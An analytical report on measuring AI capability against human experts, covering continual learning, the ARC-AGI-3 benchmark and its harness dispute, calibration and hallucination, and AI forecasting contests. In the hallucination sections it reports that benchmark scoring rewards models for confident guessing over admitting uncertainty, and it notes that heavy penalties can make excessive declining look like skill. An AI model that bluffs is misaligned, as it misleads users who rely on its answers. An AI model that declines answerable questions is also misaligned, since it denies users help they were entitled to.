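The AI researcher François Chollet built a definition of intelligence around learning in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice. Intelligence, in his definition, is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how unfamiliar the tasks were. In outline:

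intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how much the test situations differ from those in training. The full formula also averages over the courses of training that could bring the system to the required skill.

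Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with 1 unit of priors. One needs 4 units of experience and the other needs 49. The first scores 0.5 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.1 and the second scores 0.5 ÷ (1 + 49) = 0.01. The first is ten times as intelligent on this task, although a test of final skill would rank them equal.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and no general procedure can find that length. Test designers can still use the definition by choosing unfamiliar tasks, limiting how much prior knowledge helps, and counting how much experience each participant needs.

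Morris and colleagues rate performance regardless of how a system acquired it, so the two systems in the example would get the same level for that task. The difference between them matters when the task is itself to learn something. An Expert learner would have to do at least as well as nine in ten adults after the same instruction and practice. Nearly all adults can learn a new game or office procedure, so it makes little difference here whether the comparison is with skilled adults or adults in general, although it makes a large difference for programming.

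### How present systems learn

A language model's weights are the numbers its developer adjusts during training. They normally stay fixed while people use the model, but a system can learn in other ways.

| Way of learning | What the system keeps | How long it lasts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Instructions, examples and results in the current input | Until the session ends or the input exceeds its limit | Early material drops out, and very long inputs can impair performance |
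| Notes and external memory | Text, code and other files outside the model | As long as somebody keeps the files | Notes omit details or contain errors, or the system doesn't find the right one |
| Further training on its own results | New weights in the next version | Until later training overwrites them | Without a reliable check, the model learns its own mistakes |
| Weight updates during use | New weights in the working model | One task, or indefinitely | New learning can overwrite old skills |

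In-context learning works because a model uses its whole current input to produce each piece of text. A user can show it three invoices with the correct account codes, and the model can then code the fourth, but the next user's session starts without those examples.

A system can use notes to carry a lesson from one session to the next. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) let models keep a file of useful methods as they worked through a series of problems. GPT-4o's success rate on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, rose from 10% to 99% after it found and reused a short program that solved the puzzles. But a system can also ruin its own notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a model that rewrote 18,282 tokens (word fragments) of notes as 122 tokens in a single step. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved without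 notes. The paper recommends adding and editing separate entries instead of rewriting the whole file.

A model can learn from its successes through further training, which updates its weights. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a typical loop, in which a model generates tasks, solves them, checks the solutions with a reliable program and trains on the reasoning that worked. Developers can repeat this for millions of tasks. The paper argues that today's reasoning models can automate work only in fields where the underlying model has enough knowledge and a program can check the answers exactly. Much professional work doesn't meet the second condition. For example, nobody can immediately mark a legal strategy right or wrong. Users also don't benefit from this training until the developer releases a new version.

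The last method changes the weights while the system is working. In test-time training, a model is trained briefly on the few examples that come with a task before it answers. This technique helped entrants in a 2024 competition reach 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that Chollet introduced in 2019. Such systems can discard the changes after each puzzle, which protects their other skills but means that nothing they learned carries over to the next task. A system that keeps every change has to avoid losing skills it learned earlier.

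### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a neural network trains on something new. Suppose a tiny model predicts the price of sending a parcel by adding two weights: *a* for every parcel, and *b* only if the parcel goes abroad. It trains first on foreign parcels, which cost £10, and settles on *a* = 5 and *b* = 5. It then trains only on domestic parcels, which cost £8. Because the model doesn't use *b* for domestic parcels, training changes only *a*, which rises to 8. The model now prices domestic parcels correctly, but it predicts 8 + 5 = £13 for foreign ones.

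The model could have fit both prices, with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2. It forgot the foreign price because nothing in the second round of training kept that price correct. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989 with a small network that learned to add 1 to other numbers, then lost much of this ability when it learned to add 2.

Mixing some foreign parcels into the second round would solve the problem in the example. Researchers call this replay, and it requires the developer to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. Other methods limit which weights can change. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, gave a model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots most specific to the new facts. The model's score on a test of older knowledge fell by 89% with ordinary training on those facts, by 71% with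 a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and by 11% with sparse memory finetuning. The model learned just as much new material with the sparse method.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote its own study notes about a passage and then trained on them. A second process rewarded the notes that led to the best results. The model then answered 47.0% of questions correctly without the passage in its input, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But when it trained on one passage after another, it gradually lost what it had learned from the earlier ones. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a copy of the model that has a worked example in its input teaches the original, which does not. In their experiments, a single model learned several skills in sequence without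 getting worse at earlier ones.

These results are encouraging, but they come from short sequences of lessons. A working professional learns from thousands of cases over many years, often without anybody marking where one lesson ends and the next begins. Tests of long-term memory in chat systems are closer to ordinary use. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about long conversation histories, including some about facts that the user later corrected. The commercial assistants and long-context models of the time lost about 30% of their accuracy when they had to remember information across many sessions. Those systems are now old, and the questions mostly test recall of facts, not whether experience makes a system better at its work.

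David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers on learning from rewards, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that experience should become the main source of AI progress. They say that models trained on human writing are running short of good new data and cannot discover much beyond human knowledge. They want agents that learn continuously over months or years, act in the world and receive rewards based on measurable results. For example, a health agent could follow someone's sleep and activity for months and adjust its advice.

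Their best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with proof-checking software. This shows how much a system can learn when feedback is immediate and exact. The health agent, by contrast, would wait months for noisy results and might never be able to determine whether its advice had caused them. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for human expertise seem to apply here too, since more experience helps only if the learner can tell what went well.

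### The ARC-AGI-3 test

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation with Mike Knoop to run tests based on his definition. In the first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the participant sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. These tests became less useful as models grew familiar with the format. During testing, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the numbers that ARC assigns to colours, although the instructions included neither this numbering nor the name of the test.

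ARC-AGI-3 replaces these puzzles with 135 small games, which the foundation calls environments. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, identify the goal and plan a way to reach it.

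Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so the games rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They also used automated random play to find levels a player could win by luck. Twenty-five of the games are public. The foundation uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its own competition.

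An AI system's score for each completed level is (*h* ÷ *a*)², where *h* is the human baseline number of moves and *a* is the number the system made. If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Beating the baseline earns limited extra credit, which can make up for a lower score on another level of the same game. Later levels count for more. In the paper's five-level example, the first level contributes 1/15 of the game's score and the fifth 5/15.

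Suppose a system completes the first three of those five levels, each in twice the human number of moves. It scores 6/15 × 25% = 10% for the game, despite completing 60% of the levels. A system can therefore make some progress and still score near zero. The scoring also ignores thinking time and computing power. A model may reason for any length of time between moves, because the aim is to measure how much experience of the game it needs.

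When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Scores were then measured against the second-best of ten human players. The ARC Prize Foundation switched to a median because one lucky player could set an unreasonably strict standard. Its revised paper gives the best score at release as 0.50%, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% for that model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features.

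Some of this rise may come from familiarity with the type of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are for Opus 5 and don't show how much familiarity helped Astra.

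Astra's records show it working out rules and using them. It wrote compact notes in its own notation, listing each object's position, the rules it had inferred and its next moves in order. Once the latest models understand a game, they generally finish it about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they won.

### The dispute over the harness

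A harness is the software around a model, and in ARC-AGI-3 it determines what the model retains between moves. The standard harness keeps the model's replies, including any notes, but not its private reasoning. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier moves and brief notes after each move but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold only about 40 grids.

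OpenAI turned on two general settings that it already used in its products. One retains the private reasoning from earlier moves. The other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of deleting its beginning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score is from the harder, semi-private games.

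ARC Prize now reports a second result for each model, using a "Provider Adapter" that retains information through the provider's own memory features. For Astra, these are retained reasoning and compaction. The adapter contains no hints about the games, so Astra still has to work out the rules itself. The next table shows Astra's scores at six settings for how much it reasons before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
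|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scores higher at its lowest reasoning setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the software around the model made more difference than the amount of reasoning. But the same software would not have produced this score with a weaker model, since GPT-5.6 Sol had similar memory features in OpenAI's test and reached only 38.3%, on easier games. The adapter lets Astra build on what it has already worked out. The published scores don't show how much of the gain comes from retained reasoning and how much from compaction.

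On the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and only 17.5% with a little, which looks odd. This may be because a model with no private reasoning writes more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

The foundation defends the standard harness because the harness treats every provider's model alike, and because the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. It also has good reason to distrust harnesses designed for particular games. In early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Chollet now distinguishes such harnesses from general settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3. He considers these settings fair as long as testers report them along with the cost.

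This distinction is sensible, and for a rating on the DeepMind ladder the adapter result is more relevant because it comes closer to testing the whole system that people use, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. Human players also remember what they were thinking one move earlier, so a harness that erases a model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. With either setup, Astra costs more than a person. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

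### Why the human baseline is not the 90th percentile

ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions. About ten people tried each game, and no one saw the same game twice. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the foundation's paper reports 486.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one, not that a typical person completes them all. The published figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

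For each level, the human baseline is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. It excludes people who gave up or got stuck, so the standard varies between levels. All ten players completed one public game, so its baselines are close to the middle of the whole group. Only 2 of 14 completed another, so the baseline for its last level is the median of the top two players. A system with a perfect score at least matched these baselines overall, but the score does not correspond to any single percentile of human players.

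Ten players are also too few to locate the 90th percentile. A random sample of ten has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of falling entirely below it, so a system could beat all ten and still fall short of Expert.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. It probably ranks well above the median, but ARC Prize doesn't say what share of people it outperforms. That share depends on how much players' results vary. Finishing in 24 moves would be exceptional if half the players needed between 45 and 55, but might be merely good if results ranged from 15 to 200. A test of Level 3 would have to rank Astra among several hundred new players on each game and count those who failed to finish.

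### Whether learning has to last

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning over a short period. Most people who finish a game do so within 20 minutes, and the designers made the games different from each other so that playing one would help little with the next. Astra's results are excellent, but they don't show whether it would remember a game a month later or get better at its job after a hundred cases.

Some researchers regard durable learning as essential for general intelligence. Reflecting this view, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage, and Silver and Sutton describe agents that learn for years. On this view, a system that starts each session afresh is like a talented new employee who never gets past the first day. Notes help, but they contain only the information the system selected. A radiologist who has seen 50,000 scans may recognise a tumour without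 being able to explain how, and written notes alone probably could not pass on that ability.

The opposing view is that long inputs and good memory tools are enough. Since Morris and colleagues judge only what a system can do, it shouldn't matter whether a lesson is in the weights or in a file. Doctors also rely on patients' notes, and no one considers them less competent for it. Files can hold skills as well as facts, in the form of programs that another session can reuse. When ARC Prize tested Astra in a harness that let it run code, the model wrote its own software for each game, including programs to find a path through a maze and predict the movements of guards.

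The second view is right that the definition of Level 3 doesn't require changes to the weights. But memory tools still have to produce learning that lasts, and success in a short game is weak evidence that they do. Over a year of work, a system would accumulate far more material than it could read at once. It would have to decide what to keep, which the model that cut its notes to 122 tokens failed to do well. It would also have to find what it kept when a similar case came up, and correct notes that turned out to be wrong.

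In a direct test, testers would teach the system and a group of adults the same unfamiliar job, with the same feedback. After several weeks of other work, everyone would return to the first job, with new cases and altered rules. To count as Expert, the system would have to match the top tenth of the adults in both how quickly it learned the job and how much it retained. It should be allowed to use any memory it has in ordinary use, and the people should be allowed to keep notes.

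## Handling uncertainty

Professionals often have to decide before they have all the facts. A doctor may start treatment before the test results are back, and a lawyer has to advise a client without knowing what the other side will argue. Such decisions require three abilities: estimating how likely one is to be right, acting well on incomplete information, and knowing when to ask for help or decline. Someone can have one without the others. An accountant, for example, may know exactly how unsure she is about a tax rule and still file the return without checking the rule.

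DeepMind's two frameworks treat these abilities differently.

| Ability | Levels of AGI | DeepMind's 2026 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how likely one is to be right | Calibration, a sub-skill of knowing when to ask for help | Confidence calibration, part of metacognition |
| Acting well when facts are incomplete | No separate entry | Spread across reasoning, planning and problem solving |
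| Knowing when to ask or decline | A metacognitive task that an AGI benchmark should include | No separate entry; the closest is knowledge of one's limitations |

Morris and colleagues suggest that a system may need strong metacognitive abilities, including knowing when to ask a human for help, to work well as a collaborator, expert or agent. Burnell and colleagues do not include asking for help in their ten faculties. They class willingness to take risks as a propensity, something a system tends to do rather than something it can do, and they want testers to measure propensities separately. A system could therefore have an excellent cognitive profile, including good calibration, and still guess when it should ask for help.

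### Calibration and the Brier score

A perfectly calibrated system gets 70% of its answers right when it is 70% confident, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. A system can be miscalibrated even if its average confidence matches its overall accuracy. For example, if a system is 90% confident in half its answers and 50% confident in the rest, but gets 70% of each half right, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 70%, but it is overconfident in the first half and underconfident in the second.

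The Brier score measures how accurate stated probabilities are. It is the average squared difference between the probability given for each answer or forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose a system assigns a 90% probability to each of ten answers being right, and seven are. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the average score, where lower is better, is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25. Had it assigned 70%, the score would have been (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) ÷ 10 = 0.21. Assigning 50% to every answer also scores 0.25, so overconfidence cancelled all the benefit of the first system's accuracy.

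In general, if a system states a probability *p* for statements that are true a fraction *q* of the time, its expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is the penalty for poor calibration, which is 0.04 in the example. The second is the uncertainty that remains even when *p* equals *q*.

An expert has to tell cases apart as well as be calibrated. Imagine 200 patients with the same symptom, 60 of whom have a serious disease. One system gives every patient a 30% chance of having it. Another gives 50 patients a 90% chance and the other 150 a 10% chance, and the disease turns out to be present in 45 of the first group and 15 of the second. Both systems are perfectly calibrated. The first has a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better) and is useless for deciding whom to treat, because it gives every patient the overall frequency of the disease, known as the base rate. The second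 scores 0.09 because it also separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones, which forecasters call discrimination.

Brier scores are comparable only when they come from the same questions. If a disease affects 1% of patients, a system that assigns each of them a 1% probability scores 0.0099, far better than the useful system in the example, even though it doesn't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. To rate a system as Expert, testers would need to compare its score with those of skilled adults judging the same cases.

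### Why language models guess

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper explains such errors in two stages.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, produces the first errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Anyone can use a model as a sorter by accepting as valid the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. Roughly, the model's error rate when generating statements is at least twice its error rate as a sorter, so if it sorts 10% of statements wrongly, at least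 about 20% of the statements it generates will be errors.

A model can learn spelling from its patterns, but birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can reliably give a person's birthday only if the date was in its training data. The number of facts that appear exactly once in that data gives an estimate of how many are missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, one should expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions.

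This result builds on Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). In the title, "calibrated" describes the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text, not the confidence it expresses to a user. A model with no information about someone's birthday might reasonably give each date a probability of 1 in 365. If it then has to produce one date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, and the reader will see the date but not its low probability.

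The 2025 paper limits the claim to pretrained models. Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know", and a program that looks up answers in a reliable database and otherwise declines would never hallucinate. But later training can also damage calibration. OpenAI's data on GPT-4, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning (training with rewards).

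Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and deducts *c* points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (1 + *c*).

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
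| 9 | 90% |

With no penalty, even a wild guess has a better expected score than an honest "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining, while the tenth, WildBench, could give some. They argue that developers who optimise models for such tests are training them to bluff. Their remedy is to add a penalty to the main benchmarks and state the required confidence in the instructions, much as some school examinations warn candidates that wrong answers lose marks. (For a threshold of 75% they print a penalty of 2 points, but their own formula gives 3.)

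OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table show these results with different penalties applied.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
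| Points per 100 questions, 1 lost per error | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, 3 lost per error | −56 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. A penalty of one-twentieth of a point per error would reverse the order. The newer model still answered too many questions. It was right on only 46% of those it answered, so with a penalty of 1 point per error it would have scored higher by declining them all. It wasn't told about a penalty, however, and might have declined more often if it had been. OpenAI compares the models only with each other, so these figures don't show how either would rank among people.

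### Would penalties stop the guessing?

The argument's arithmetic is sound, but its account of what causes hallucination is less certain. Kalai and colleagues support it with proofs and a survey of benchmarks, but they do not train a model under different scoring to see whether it hallucinates less. OpenAI's figures suggest that a developer can release a model that declines more questions without waiting for leaderboards to change their scoring. OpenAI released one that declined half the questions and lost 2 points of accuracy on SimpleQA, while most public tests still gave no credit for declining.

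A penalty also helps only if the system can estimate its own chances of being right. Suppose the system that is 90% sure and right 70% of the time is told that each error loses 3 points. It answers, because 90% is above the 75% threshold, and expects to earn 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points per question. Because it is overconfident, it instead loses 0.2 points on average. OpenAI argues that estimating one's chances is often easier than answering correctly, and can even be easier for a weaker model. A model with no Māori can safely decline every question in Māori, while one with a little has to work out which questions it can handle.

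Setting the penalty is also difficult, because a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film title. Kalai and colleagues accept that matching each penalty to the likely harm would be impractical. They prefer to announce a single threshold, even an arbitrary one, so that every model faces the same known rule. This makes scoring fair, but it doesn't test whether a system can choose a suitable threshold on its own, as a professional must.

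Heavy penalties for errors can also make excessive caution look like skill. If each error lost 3 points, a program that declined every question would outscore both OpenAI models despite being useless. For an Expert rating, testers should therefore report how often a system answers correctly, answers incorrectly and declines to answer, and compare all three rates with those of skilled people under the same rules.

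### Asking instead of guessing

When an assistant is unsure, asking a question is often more useful than declining. A good question gives the assistant new information, but it also takes somebody's time.

Suppose an AI accountant is 80% sure that an invoice is for new equipment rather than repairs. A correct entry earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. Guessing is worth 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, and leaving the entry blank is worth 0. If the manager always gives the right answer and her time is valued at 0.2 points, asking her is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 points and is the best choice. If she is busy and her time is valued at 0.9 points, asking is worth only 0.1, and the AI should guess.

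If interrupting the user carries a penalty of *k*, asking is better than guessing whenever the chance of being right is below 1 − *k* ÷ (1 + *c*). In the example, that threshold is 95% for the question with the low interruption penalty and 77.5% for the one with the high penalty. An expert assistant therefore needs to estimate its chance of being right, how serious a mistake would be and how much its user minds being interrupted. Estimating the last requires modelling other people's wishes, which may be why Morris and colleagues discuss help-seeking alongside theory of mind.

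OpenAI says in its published guidelines for its models that indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. Common tests don't measure whether the models do this. Under right-or-wrong grading, a request for clarification gets the same zero as a mistake. SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, checks only whether a model's change to some software passes a set of automatic tests, so a model can get full marks for a lucky guess about what an ambiguous request means but gets none for stopping to ask.

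A high score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that an agent asks questions when it should. Testers could get better evidence by giving agents and experienced professionals the same assignments, some missing an important detail, and letting both ask a client questions, with a stated penalty for each question. Testers could then count unnecessary questions as well as avoidable mistakes.

### Forecasting against people

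Forecasting tournaments provide a much better comparison with humans. Participants give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. The best-known tournaments use different groups of people for the comparison.

| Contest | Human side of the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | The median forecast of a group of superforecasters, collected in 2024 | Several AI systems statistically level |
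| FutureEval teams, summer 2026 | A team of ten top forecasters | Humans ahead by an insignificant 0.26 points per question |
| FutureEval individuals, summer 2026 | The same ten people, ranked separately | Humans in the top four places |
| Metaculus Cup, September 2026 | Hundreds of individual entrants, up to the best performer | AI systems first, second and fifth |

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the benchmark ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, it uses "market" questions from forecasting platforms and "dataset" questions that software generates from sources such as economic statistics. Superforecasters are people with outstanding forecasting records. A 2015 study found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

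In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for the comparison was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large would arise by chance 41% of the time if both were equally accurate. Submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove equality, because a test with too few questions can fail to detect a real difference.

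A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* called it unfair to compare one model with the median of a crowd. The objection has some merit, because combining forecasts cancels out individual errors. If three people give an event a 50%, 70% and 90% chance and it happens, their Brier scores average about 0.12, while the median forecast scores 0.09 (lower is better). If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.52 and the median scores 0.49. But Cassi's system also combines several models, so human crowds are no longer the only ones with this advantage.

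Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the benchmark favors the machines. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its main complaints are specific. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with forecasts on newer questions. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their estimates. The institute acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

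Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy the market price. ForecastBench shows participants the current price for market questions, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether any forecaster had improved on the price. As of 11 August, 442 forecasters had done worse than the price they saw, and none had beaten it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest to beating it. On these questions, then, parity between the best AI system and the human group shows that both stayed near the market price, but is little evidence of which has the better independent judgement.

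**FutureEval.** Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI systems with its "Pros", a selected group of its best forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of leading bots against a team of Pros in six seasons. A score below zero means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
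| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead was statistically significant in three of the five earlier seasons, but the summer result was close to a tie (p = 0.935). The near-tie came sooner than some had expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027, but it based that date on models with a standard prompt, not on purpose-built bots, which add software to a model. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, found that in autumn 2025 the top five bots beat the plain models they used by 5 to 11 points per question, about as much as models improve in nine months.

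The individual ranking is less favourable to AI than the team result. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places. A team of the ten best bots nearly matched the Pros, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. AI forecasters therefore vary in skill, and any rating would have to be for a specific system.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the bot, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The winner has to beat only the other entrants, and Hindustan Times points out that the humans among them are not necessarily the world's best. The Cup also rewards participants for being close to the truth for as long as possible, which suits software that can check the news all day. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose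 author works with an AI forecasting company, describes recent Cup results as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests.

An earlier Cup shows how much the comparison group matters. In spring 2026, a bot that Metaculus built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, which put it in the top 3%, well above the Expert threshold. But many of those people answered only a few questions and so had little chance to collect points. Among the 54 participants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot also ranked 33rd, which is below the median and so short of even the Competent level.

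### How far the forecasting results can be trusted

Live contests are more reliable than tests on past events. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed parity with superforecasters well before the July announcement, based on a Brier score of 0.108 against their median of 0.111. The outcomes were already known when the system made its forecasts, and the paper acknowledges that some search results may have leaked the answers, a problem it measured in 1.65% of results. A trial comparing the system with market prices on 64 live questions was too small to show which was more accurate. *AI forecasting in 2026* therefore does not treat the claim as settled. It also cites research in which models told to ignore what they knew about an outcome still did much better than models that didn't know it.

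Tournament bots' probabilities also need correcting for calibration. Many developers use Platt scaling, which fits a curve to a bot's past probabilities and their outcomes, then uses it to adjust later forecasts. When Metaculus applied this to bots' forecasts from early 2025, their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016. The correction adds no knowledge about any particular event, so the improvement comes entirely from better calibration. Under Morris and colleagues' rule of judging what a system can do, calibration achieved this way counts. But fitting the curve requires a record of similar questions with known outcomes, which a system may not have when it starts an unfamiliar job.

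The human standard is also changing, because skilled forecasters now use AI for research. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports an experiment with 991 people in which a GPT-4-Turbo assistant improved human accuracy by 24% to 28%. A contest between bots and Pros therefore partly compares AI working alone with AI working with an expert. That comparison is reasonable for an employer deciding whether to keep the expert, but it is less informative about how well people forecast without AI.

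Together, these contests suggest that the best forecasting systems perform about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. That probably puts the systems above the 90th percentile of people who forecast regularly, but none of the contests measures that percentile directly.

### From forecasts to decisions

Acting well takes more than a good forecast, so a test of decisions has to include the options and what they cost. Suppose a storm would do £100,000 of damage to a factory, and closing the factory beforehand would prevent the damage at a cost of £20,000. The owner should close it if the chance of a storm is above 20%. Forecasting 40% when the true chance is 30% and forecasting 15% when it is 25% are both errors of 10 percentage points, and each worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01. The first error does no harm because the owner still closes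 the factory, but the second leads the owner to keep it open, which costs £5,000 more on average than closing it.

Most professional decisions also depend on conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if we take a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute believed that the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

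Conditional questions are hard to mark because only one of the options happens. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. A government may be more likely to lose an election during a recession, so a recession may be more likely to follow a change of government even if the new government did not cause it. To separate causation from correlation, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and play on. They can then compare a system's prediction with the decision's actual effect within the game.

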